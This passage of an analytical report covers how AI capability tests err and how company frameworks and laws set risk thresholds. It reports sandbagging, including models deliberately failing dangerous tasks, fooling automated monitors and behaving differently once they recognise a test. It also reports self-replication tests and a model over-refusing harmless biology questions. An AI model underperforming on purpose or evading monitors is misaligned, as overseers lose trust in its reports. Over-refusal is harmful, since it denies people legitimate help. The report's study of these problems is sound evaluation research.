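Scores can also be too high. If test questions and their answers end up in the training data, a model can succeed by remembering them. Suppose a model can answer 60 percent of a test's questions without having seen them before, but has memorized a random fifth of the test. Its expected score will be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68 percent. Companies may also train a model on similar problems, which Hong and colleagues compare to teaching a student to the SAT. The model may gain real skill this way, but less than its score implies.

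Neither effect has a well-established size in current models, partly because companies rarely publish their training data. Testers can check for leaks by writing new questions of the same kind and seeing whether the score drops. Leaks are probably a smaller problem for the most dangerous capabilities, because testers such as AISI keep the tasks for those capabilities secret.

A test also stops being informative once models reach its maximum score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 percent on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model explores unfamiliar environments, and 100 percent on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. A model that completes 50 out of 50 tasks very likely has a true success rate of at least 94 percent on similar tasks, but the result doesn't show whether it would complete most harder tasks or none.

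In 2026, AISI tried to estimate models' time horizons for cybersecurity using a set of tasks, the longest of which takes a person 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on the longest tasks almost every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, so the intervals around their estimated time horizons had very high upper ends. A regulator can still use a test that a model almost always passes to show that the model is above a line within the test's range, but not to show how far above it is or that it is below some higher line.

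### Models that recognize a test

A model could also score low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Models can do this when told to. AISI reports that they can deliberately fail dangerous tasks while doing as well as ever on harmless ones, and can be subtle enough to fool automated monitors.

In 2025, AISI looked for signs that models underperform unprompted. It used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its tests for reasoning about underperforming, and found none. If the transcripts were independent, fewer than about 1 in 900 test runs would contain such reasoning in a form the monitor could recognize. That is reassuring about the models of the time, but the monitor can detect only reasoning that a model writes down. In a few cases, models identified that they were being tested and behaved differently.

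Detecting deliberate failures may also get harder. AISI compared monitors that read a model's output with probes that look for signs of deception in its internal activity. On small models, the probes worked well at every level of difficulty, while the monitors got worse as the tasks got harder. On a larger model with a more complex task, both were less accurate. Models make more genuine mistakes on hard tasks, and monitors have trouble distinguishing these from deliberate failures.

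Researchers have not firmly established how much any of this lowers real scores. The replay of the Mythos 5 incident suggests that models recognize tests often enough to matter. But the replay tested behavior, and it's less clear why a model would hide an ability unless its training had given it a reason to avoid high scores.

### Tasks that stand in for the real danger

Testers can't directly test whether a model would help cause a catastrophe, so they choose tasks that resemble parts of one. AISI found that people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus if they used AI instead of the internet alone (interval 2.8 to 7.9). It checked some of the AI-written plans in a laboratory. But a workable plan is only one step, and the laboratory trial described earlier found no clear benefit for beginners who had to do the work by hand,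 though its interval was much wider.

Averaging over the steps can also mislead. AISI's tests of self-replication, in which a model would copy itself to other computers, cover several stages. The best models were good at the early ones, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled with the later ones. Suppose a model succeeds 90, 90, 50 and 10 percent of the time at four stages. It averages 60 percent but gets through all four only 4 percent of the time. A model that succeeds 60 percent of the time at every stage has the same average but gets through all four 13 percent of the time.

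A poor stand-in can also make a model look less dangerous than it is. A test that gives each agent its own isolated task wouldn't measure what hundreds of agents can do when they work together, as they did in the Hugging Face break-in.

Estimates of benefit have the same problem. In Hong's November tests on Epoch AI's own work, even the two models at the top of Epoch's benchmark index fell short. In an earlier round in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 percent of the requirements on average, yet Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade, so their scores largely don't reflect the models' weakness at judgment.

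These comparisons have sampling error too. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had only 11 tasks, too few to rank models that are close together. They also report that Epoch, in its latest reviews of other people's benchmarks, verified one, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge another four.

### Best performance and reliable performance

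Even a perfect test of one ability can yield several different scores, because people need different things from a model. Someone who relies on it for routine work needs it to succeed nearly every time. An attacker may need only one success in many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

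chance of succeeding every time = p^k

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 | Ten successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | Almost 0 |
| 10% | 65% | Almost 0 |
| 60% | 99.99% | 0.6% |
| 97% | Almost 100% | 74% |
| 99.9% | Almost 100% | 99% |

A model with a 10 percent success rate is useless for most work but gives a patient attacker good odds.

In the 50-task example, the model always completed 22 tasks and had an even chance on each of 16 others. Over ten runs, it would almost certainly complete 38 tasks (76 percent) at least once, but only 22 (44 percent) every time. Its average of 60 percent is below the regulator's 70 percent line, but the score that matters to an attacker with ten tries is 76 percent, which is above the line.

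*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between succeeding once and succeeding consistently for 18 models. Its 544 questions come in groups of four close variants and are easy for most people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, and rose to 100 percent when one success was enough.

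The difference was much larger for weaker models. Among 12 representative models, scores for best performance ranged from 98.5 to 100 percent, while scores for reliable performance ranged from 18.6 to 92.4 percent. Models with almost the same best performance can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are. Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had gotten wrong in four tries, so the gap is probably smaller on typical easy questions. The questions are also harmless, and 73 percent of the wrong answers came from mistakes in visual perception, which matters little for writing malicious code.

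How much repeated attempts help an attacker depends on whether the attacker can recognize a success and keep trying after a failure. A hacker can run a piece of code, see at once whether it works, and try again for a few cents. Someone trying to make a pathogen may spend weeks on each attempt and have no safe way to check the result. Failed attempts can also alert the victim or the police. A model's best result over many attempts is therefore the right measure for much of cybersecurity, but it may overstate the danger in biology.

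If a regulator plots danger and benefit against the same average score, the danger from tasks that need only one success will start rising at lower scores than the benefit from tasks that need reliability. A model can still help at modest levels, because it becomes reliable at easy tasks before it can do hard ones even once. The regulator therefore has to measure reliability on everyday tasks and best performance on dangerous ones.

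### Which errors does more testing reduce?

Using too few tasks produces classical error, since scores scatter around the true value. The size of this error is known, so statisticians can correct for it. If true success rates vary across models with a standard deviation of 15 points, a 50-task test has a reliability ratio of about 0.82, well above the 0.5 in the earlier net benefit example. On its own, this error would only slightly distort the estimated turning point.

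A judge's preference for a particular model's style stays the same when the test is repeated, so repetition doesn't remove it. But these preferences differ between judges, so averaging over many judges turns most of this bias into ordinary random error, although any bias the judges share remains.

Stand-in tasks introduce something closer to Berkson error. Models with the same score on a biology test differ in how much they could help an attacker, just as people who live near the same air-quality monitor breathe different amounts of pollution. More questions of the same kind make the score more precise but don't reduce those differences, so the tester needs tasks closer to the real danger. Models that reach the maximum score also differ in true capability, but they are all at or above the test's upper limit, so they don't vary around a known average as they would with true Berkson error.

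Weak elicitation and leaked questions cause systematic error, which pushes scores in one direction. Suppose weak elicitation lowers a score by 15 points. The typical total error is the square root of the squared bias plus the squared standard error:

| Number of tasks | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.9 points | 16.5 points |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points | 15.0 points |

Testing a model on a hundred times as many tasks would barely improve the estimate of its capability. It would also put a very narrow confidence interval around the wrong number, which could lead a regulator to trust it too much. The money would be better spent on a bigger token budget and better tools for the agent.

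Elicitation error probably varies between models, so using the same test to set and enforce the limit wouldn't fully cancel it out. The newest models in AISI's study kept improving with budgets above 100 million tokens, so a test with a fixed budget may underestimate them more than it did older models.

Deliberate underperformance could be worse, because it might begin only when a model is capable enough to recognize the test and understand what a high score would lead to. More capable models could then score lower than weaker ones, so a limit based on the weaker models' scores would not apply to them. Fine-tuning a model on similar tasks can sometimes bring out an ability it doesn't otherwise show. AISI often lacked the access to do this, but a regulator could require companies to provide it.

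## Where do companies and laws draw their lines now?

Companies have drawn lines without waiting for better tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a document that lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

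Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took its current form in July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) did so in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, and the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, most of which dates to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### The wording of the thresholds

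OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. The table paraphrases what a model has to do to cross each company's lines.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, lower line | Gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm |
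| Biology, upper line | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without people | Replaces the scarce specialists needed to develop new weapons | Helps the same attackers enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Cyberattack | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws. Critical: does this with unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack | None | Adds expected harm at severe scale |
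| AI research | High: is worth a good mid-career engineer to every researcher. Critical: outperforms human research scientists, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 | Could replace all the company's researchers, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or could replace any Google team working on AI capabilities |
| Manipulation | None since April 2025 | None | Changes beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings enough to add expected harm at severe scale |

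OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, while most of Google DeepMind's describe the harm that would follow. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model can therefore cross one company's line for cyberattacks and not the other's. For example, a model that can break into well-defended networks by itself meets OpenAI's High threshold. If defenders have already used it to repair most of the flaws it would exploit, it may add too little expected harm to meet Google DeepMind's. Testers can check OpenAI's threshold with hacking tasks, but checking Google DeepMind's also requires estimating how many people would attack and how much damage they would do.

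Anthropic's biology thresholds combine the two approaches by describing both a capability and the size of the harm it could cause. For new weapons, that harm is an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

The thresholds for AI research are the easiest to compare because two of them include numbers. METR estimated a roughly twofold speedup at Anthropic, which is close to Anthropic's threshold. It would fall well short of OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires a fivefold speedup that lasts several months. The comparison is rough because the two companies use different baseline periods. Anthropic has had trouble defining its threshold. In July it added that steady progress doesn't count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI's help.

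### The persuasion risks that OpenAI stopped tracking

OpenAI's first framework, published in 2023, had a persuasion category that covered both written content and conversation. The Critical threshold was content strong enough "to convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their own interest, as Mowshowitz quotes it in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Even the most persuasive models in the experiments described earlier fell far short of that threshold.

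In April 2025 OpenAI removed its persuasion category. It argued that many persuasion risks need solutions across society and don't fit its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI also tracks only harms that people feel immediately or cannot remedy, so a slow shift in public opinion would be unlikely to qualify, however large. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI now handles persuasion through rules on model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. Mowshowitz agrees that society has to respond too, but thinks this does not excuse the company.

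OpenAI has since returned to the subject of persuasion to comply with Californian and EU rules. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, as one of four risks, but defines capability levels only for the other three. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing a model's persuasiveness beforehand. The persuasion experiments partly support this, since whether a model helped or harmed depended mostly on what it was used for, but a company can only monitor use of its own services.

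### Dangerous compared with what?

Each company measures uplift from a different baseline. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for new weapons, with the best AI models of 2023. Suppose an attacker's chance of success is 1 percent with the tools of 2021, 4 percent with a rival's model that is already available, and 5 percent with a new model. The new model multiplies the attacker's chance of success by 5 under OpenAI's baseline, but by 1.25 compared with the rival's model.

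A fixed baseline keeps the line from moving as models improve. If companies compared each model only with the previous one, many small increases in capability could add up to a large danger without any single increase crossing the line.

All three companies, though, take rivals into account when choosing safeguards. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, but only if it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival, and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind considers rivals' models when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

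Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place soon enough. Since February 2026, its policy has separated what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones would determine how fast the industry moves. It still promises to delay in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a model that passes its AI research threshold.

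### Acting without proof

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter protections against biological and chemical misuse without having established that the model had crossed the company's threshold. That August, OpenAI similarly treated GPT-5 as High capability in biology without definitive evidence. By December, OpenAI was planning as though its new models could pose a high risk, according to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*.

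OpenAI has treated models as over a line when it could not rule out that they had crossed it, even without direct evidence. It now describes this as a safety margin. The table uses the earlier example of a line at 70 percent of hacking tasks to show how much the burden of proof matters. It gives the lowest score that triggers safeguards, using 95 percent intervals.

| | Test with 50 tasks | Test with 200 tasks |
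|---|---|---|
| Safeguards apply unless the company can rule out a crossing | 29 tasks (58%) | 127 tasks (64%) |
| Safeguards apply only if the company can prove a crossing | 41 tasks (82%) | 152 tasks (76%) |

Under the first rule, a small test leads to stricter treatment, so developers that want fewer restrictions have a reason to test more. The second rule favors developers that run small tests. Toxicologists face the same choice between the benchmark dose, which rewards better studies, and the older method, which rewards weaker ones.

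Neither row allows for poor elicitation, where testing fails to bring out a model's full ability, and adding more tasks would not reveal the problem. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model deliberately underperforms, the framework calls for a better elicitation method or a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. This rule may become harder to apply as models get better at hiding underperformance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform on tests without being detected.

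More testing has not settled whether models pass biology thresholds. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes even the lower of its two. It later concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had passed only the lower threshold, but introduced protections for both.

When this caution is mistaken, it blocks harmless uses, such as the biology questions that Claude Opus 5.5 refused. It is easiest to justify when the safeguards impose little burden or are well targeted.

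### Buffers and safety margins

In early versions of its policy, Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, the computing power used in training adjusted for improvements in efficiency. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, meaning that its tests would flag a model with one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the danger level. It also tested after every fourfold increase, so a model was unlikely to cross the whole buffer between tests.

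Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature for anyone to say how large a buffer should be. The required size also depends on the pace of progress. Elsewhere in its policy, Anthropic gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that pace, a sixfold buffer lasts about 10 months. If progress is twice as fast, the buffer lasts about five months.

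Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds low enough that a model should trigger one before it can reach the danger level between two full assessments. The company says it may test more often or move a threshold if progress makes the gap between the alert and the danger level too small. It may also move a threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the model is still far from the danger level. Moving it then is sensible if the first estimate was poor, but it also lets a company adjust the warning to suit the model.

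*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends margins of safety to allow for uncertainty in the risk and the safeguards. The EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires a margin when a company judges whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for later gains in capability, tests that don't bring out a model's full abilities, and safeguards that fail. The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

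Toxicologists set a safety margin as a distance along the dose scale, but the margin OpenAI creates by treating doubtful models as over the line depends on the test. In the example above, the margin is 12 percentage points wide with 50 tasks and 6 with 200. It shrinks as random error falls, even if systematic error stays the same.

### Would intermediate warning levels help?

The highest biology thresholds describe an attacker who can complete a whole weapons project, which no company can ethically test. To conclude that a model is below the line, a company only has to point to one missing or uncertain step, while showing that it is above the line would take evidence about nearly every step. This favors the conclusion that a model is below the line, even if everyone involved is honest.

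One proposal is to add warning levels for separate steps of the process and commit in advance to the safeguards each level triggers. A warning level could depend on how much faster novices finish a laboratory task with a model, or how often an expert has to correct the model's work. Evidence about one step would then be enough to require more protection.

In the 2025 laboratory trial, far more participants grew cells than completed the main sequence, so a warning level based on cell growth would have had more data behind it. The result would still have been unclear, because the difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant.

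The main objection to new levels is that each adds another vague line, since somebody has to decide how much faster is too fast. Companies can also add safeguards without a formal trigger, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. The objection is strong when a level is defined by its consequences. Google DeepMind added lower levels in April 2026, including one for a material risk of attacks that cause "significant but not severe harm", which is no easier to measure than the level above it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the new levels but criticizes the framework's reliance on the company's own judgment. The objection is weaker when a level is defined by a task, a group of people and a number, because outsiders could check the result.

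### Two models in April 2026

Comparing companies by the thresholds their models cross can be misleading, as two models released in April 2026 show. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached the company's High threshold for cybersecurity, which formally required safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the stronger model but crossed no cyber threshold, because Anthropic's policy didn't have one.

Anthropic once planned to set a threshold for AI that can automate sophisticated attacks. According to Anterola and colleagues, the company wrote in a 2025 version of its policy that this ability could pose serious risks, but that the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. In February 2026 it dropped the category without having decided on either.

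Even without a threshold, Anthropic tested Mythos Preview's hacking ability and limited access to the model, and it says it handles legal requirements in separate documents. But its main policy did not commit it in advance to act on a dangerous result, and outsiders had no stated line to check its decision against. Counting formal triggers would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

### When a model crosses the highest line

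Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company should halt further development when a model reaches the Critical level, until it has specified adequate safeguards. The first test came on August 7, 2026, when OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and that it was pausing any work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules.

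According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run, but continued with smaller ones. The Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra, was another reason for the slowdown.

On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended web browser and combined them into a working attack on the computer running it. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra widely but limited who could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

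OpenAI therefore treated its highest line as a trigger for stronger safeguards and could still release a model that crossed it. That is consistent with the framework, which allows release once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. But OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and it was still rewriting it two weeks before the release, so it had to decide which safeguards were good enough when it already had a product to release.

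Its evidence for those safeguards was mixed. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to get around its restrictions on hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker who succeeds 8.5 percent of the time would still have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. OpenAI has other defenses, including monitors that can block an answer or stop a task, so the real chance should be lower.

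### Laws that start from computing power

Lawmakers have mostly avoided testing capability themselves. They use training compute, the number of calculations it takes to train a model, to decide which models need attention. A common estimate is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token of training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would take

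6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

| Rule | What brings a model or company under it | What counts as harm |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked January 2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Serious risks to security, the economy, or public health or safety |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations, or a decision by the European Commission | Negative effects on health, safety, security, rights or society that can spread widely |
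| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models, with over $500 million in annual revenue | The same casualty and damage figures as California |

The model in the example would fall under the EU's rules but not California's. Compute's main advantage is that it is easy to count before a model exists. But it is a poor measure of danger, as the small but persuasive Llama model showed, and a fixed compute threshold becomes less strict over time. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a model just under the threshold after two years will be about as capable as one trained with nine times as much compute at the start.

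The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses a systemic risk, but the company can argue that it doesn't. The Commission can also classify models below the threshold as systemic risks because of their capabilities or number of users. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web.

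California's law requires large developers to set their own capability thresholds, publish them and follow them, and to report serious incidents. The law does not count the risk from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model, so it roughly accounts for uplift. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers.

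SB 53's harm thresholds are far lower than those in OpenAI's own framework. An attack that killed 60 people would count as a catastrophe under the California law but would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. This is one reason OpenAI has a second framework for legal purposes. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for even larger harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems.

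The US government has since acted without a published threshold. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement that would give officials access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the arrangement, so companies and the public can't tell what level of capability or harm would lead the government to intervene again.

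### Who counts the benefit?

These laws define the harm they are meant to prevent, and none sets its line by weighing that harm against a model's benefits. A model that saved thousands of lives would be covered on the same terms as any other.

OpenAI also bases its thresholds only on harm. Google DeepMind does the same, but it considers benefits when it chooses safeguards. For models that are dangerous in cyberattacks, it recommends only moderate protection against theft, partly because stricter security would slow innovation and defenders could respond with AI of their own. It may also accept weaker security if it judges that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks.

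Anthropic comes closest to measuring net benefit. Its policy is meant to ensure that the benefits of its models exceed their harms, and Anthropic has to explain in regular risk reports whether the benefits justify the risks. The policy doesn't specify how to measure benefits or risks. It also describes the break-even point rather than the turning point, so it would allow a model at level 6 in the worked example.

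Setting a threshold without counting benefits does little damage when crossing it only requires a company to publish a report or add monitoring. OpenAI estimated in August that its monitors used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work they checked, which is expensive but leaves users with most of the benefit. The omission matters more when a company withdraws a model. For almost three weeks, Anthropic's customers lost the capabilities that only its two best models had, and a threshold that counts only harm can't be used to judge whether that loss was worth it.

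## How could a line be calculated from expected harm and benefit?

To set a threshold that reflects benefit as well as harm, a regulator has to estimate both at different levels of capability and allow for errors in the estimates. Researchers have mostly worked on the harm side so far. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends that a regulator first decide how much risk is too much, then build a risk model, which describes how an AI model's capabilities could lead to harm. The regulator then sets the threshold at the capability level where the estimated risk would pass the limit.

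### From a limit on harm to a limit on capability

Suppose a regulator will accept at most $100 million a year in expected damage from one kind of cyberattack. Criminals attempt it 1,000 times a year, each success does $10 million in damage, and none would succeed without AI. The highest acceptable chance of success is then

$100 million / (1,000 × $10 million) = 1 percent

A model that completes the attack in more than 1 percent of realistic trials is over the line. If the attack has three equally hard stages, the line is about 22 percent per stage, because 0.215³ ≈ 0.01. If criminals start making twice as many attempts, the line drops to 0.5 percent, even though the model hasn't changed. Confirming that a model is below 1 percent would take about 300 trials with no successes.

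The calculation doesn't explain why $100 million is the right limit. Regulators in other industries have mostly copied limits from one another, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. In British nuclear power, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Limits for large accidents vary much more. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country.

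Because estimates of AI risk are unreliable, the paper recommends that risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. It also warns that companies would have a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to have different assessors estimate different stages of an attack, which makes it harder for anyone to manipulate the overall estimate.

Few companies have chosen a number for how much risk they will tolerate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI's framework 0 percent for stating its risk tolerance as probability multiplied by severity. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" name a real concern but are too vague to enforce consistently.

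### A dollar figure for cyberattacks

In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues filled in a risk model for cyberattacks. They divided cybercrime into ten types and estimated how much harm a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add each year if the public could use it through the developer's servers. For each type, they multiplied the number of extra attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success. Two of the ten look like this:

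| Type of attack | Yearly attempts without AI | Extra attempts due to AI | Chance that an extra attempt succeeds | Damage per success | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | 80 million | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 50,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12.0 billion |

The ten types add up to $67.9 billion a year. About 73 percent of this comes from commodity attacks, such as phishing and email fraud, which take little skill. Skilled intrusions into company networks account for $18 billion, and the most sophisticated attacks, such as those on critical infrastructure, for about $0.25 billion.

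Anterola and colleagues say that many of their inputs are their own assumptions. The main outside figure is an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose the attempts, success rates and damages so that the ten types would add up to $500 billion, so the large share from commodity attacks is an assumption, not a finding. All the dollar results are proportional to the $500 billion estimate.

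The success rate for skilled intrusions is also uncertain. The 60 percent figure comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 attempts. When the researchers instead multiplied estimated success rates for each phase of such an attack, they got 8.4 percent. They describe this sevenfold difference as an open question.

The model leaves out defense, although an AI that finds security flaws can also help repair them. If defensive AI prevented 75 percent of the added harm from commodity attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. If it prevented all of that harm, $18.25 billion would remain.

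Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with $1 billion, the damage figure in California's law. They treat it only as a rough reference, because the law counts damage from one incident and their totals cover a year of mostly small ones. The total for public access exceeds $1 billion if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year, and also if defenders stop every added commodity attack. If both are true and the success rate is 8.4 percent, the total falls to about $0.55 billion.

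The estimate is also too low because it includes extra attempts but not better results for criminals who were already active. If AI also raised the success rate of the existing 80 million phishing attempts from 10 to 12 percent, that would add $16 billion to the estimate.

The types of attack can also overlap, since a criminal may use a stolen password to plant ransomware. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks for such calculations. A Bayesian network can represent these overlaps because it is a diagram of linked events in which the probability of each event depends on the ones leading to it.

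### Why the dollar figure doesn't locate the line

A harm model can set a capability threshold only if the harm changes with the capability being tested. Here it barely does, because the commodity figures stay the same at every score. An AI model that never completes the simulated network attack would still add about $49.9 billion in harm a year, so a $1 billion limit would rule out public access at every score on the main test.

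Anterola and colleagues therefore justify their proposed threshold differently, by treating the first completion of the whole simulated attack as a real change in what AI can do. No model before 2026 had completed it. They would require extra safeguards when the lower confidence bound on a model's completion rate, given 100 million tokens per attempt, is above zero.

One lucky run can still decide the result, although Anterola and colleagues chose a confidence bound to prevent this. With the type of interval they specify, the lower bound is above zero whenever a model succeeds at least once. The strictness of the rule therefore depends on the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 5 percent has a 60 percent chance of failing all of 10 attempts, but only an 8 percent chance of failing all of 50. They do want testers to fix the number in advance, which at least stops a company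 from choosing it after seeing the results.

### Adding benefit to the calculation

The harm estimate also depends on who can use the model and how. Anterola and colleagues multiply harm by 2 if anyone can download the weights, and by about 0.6 if the model is public but has safety filters. If only vetted users have access, the multiplier ranges from 0.001 for the least skilled criminals, who would rarely pass an identity check, to 0.09 for governments, which can pose as legitimate customers. To keep the harm below $1 billion, safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access. Nobody has measured whether any company's safeguards achieve this.

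A calculation that counts only harm will always favor the most restrictive option, and not building the model would look even better. The table adds invented benefits to show how they could change the result. In the third column, the model's yearly benefit is $120 billion with open weights, $100 billion with public access, $90 billion with filters, $40 billion with vetted access and $10 billion if only the developer uses it. In the last column, each benefit is half as large.

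| Release condition | Added harm ($ billions) | Net benefit with the larger benefits | Net benefit with half the benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 135.8 | −15.8 | −75.8 |
| Public access | 67.9 | 32.1 | −17.9 |
| Public access with filters | 39.3 | 50.7 | 5.7 |
| Vetted users only | 0.3 | 39.7 | 19.7 |
| Developer only | Less than 0.01 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

Filtered public access is best with the larger benefits, although it does 39 times as much harm as the $1 billion limit allows, and vetted access is best with the smaller ones. Anterola and colleagues did not set out to estimate how large the benefits are.

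Regulators in other industries rarely weigh expected harm against expected benefit either. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes an exception in shipping. Maritime regulators used company revenue as the measure of benefit, worked out from aviation how much benefit people seem to require for each expected death, and applied the same ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits because it can miss much of the value of a scientific discovery and would miss most of what people gain from free services.

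### Two approaches to biology

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological weapons but decline to give a figure. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that researchers have no useful count of attempts and no observed success rate or death toll. Experts can still estimate these numbers, but nobody can check the estimates against actual attacks. Anterola and colleagues also found no test of AI models that covers the whole process, has been independently validated and still leaves room for higher scores.

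Under one proposal, a future threshold would need experts to estimate how much AI helps at the stages that now stop most attackers. A computer would then run many simulations that combine these estimates and reflect their uncertainty. The threshold could apply if, for example, an attacker's chance of success more than doubled in at least 10 percent of the simulations.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the risk of an individual or very small group causing an epidemic. He considers a future AI that lets another 10 percent of people with science degrees make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. He estimates that, without new safeguards, this AI would raise the yearly probability of such an epidemic from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent. That would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which he equates to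 roughly $100 billion.

Righetti's estimate of the yearly probability with AI is very uncertain, with a 90 percent interval from 0.15 to 13 percent. Six experts and five people with strong forecasting records reviewed the report, and their median estimate was 0.6 percent. They had already seen his analysis, so this agreement is weaker evidence than 11 independent estimates would be. The result also depends on how many capable people would attempt an attack, which no test of a model can measure.

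Anterola and colleagues want a threshold that an auditor could enforce, but an interval that spans a factor of almost 90 is too wide to provide one. Righetti instead wants to know whether the risk justifies more safeguards. Even the low end of his range for expected deaths with AI, 1,200 a year, would justify considerable spending on prevention.

### The best margin when harm rises smoothly

A model's measured capability will be somewhat wrong, however a regulator estimates harm and benefit. The best safety margin depends on the size of this error and the shape of the harm curve. Two invented examples illustrate this, but regulators should not use their values for real models.

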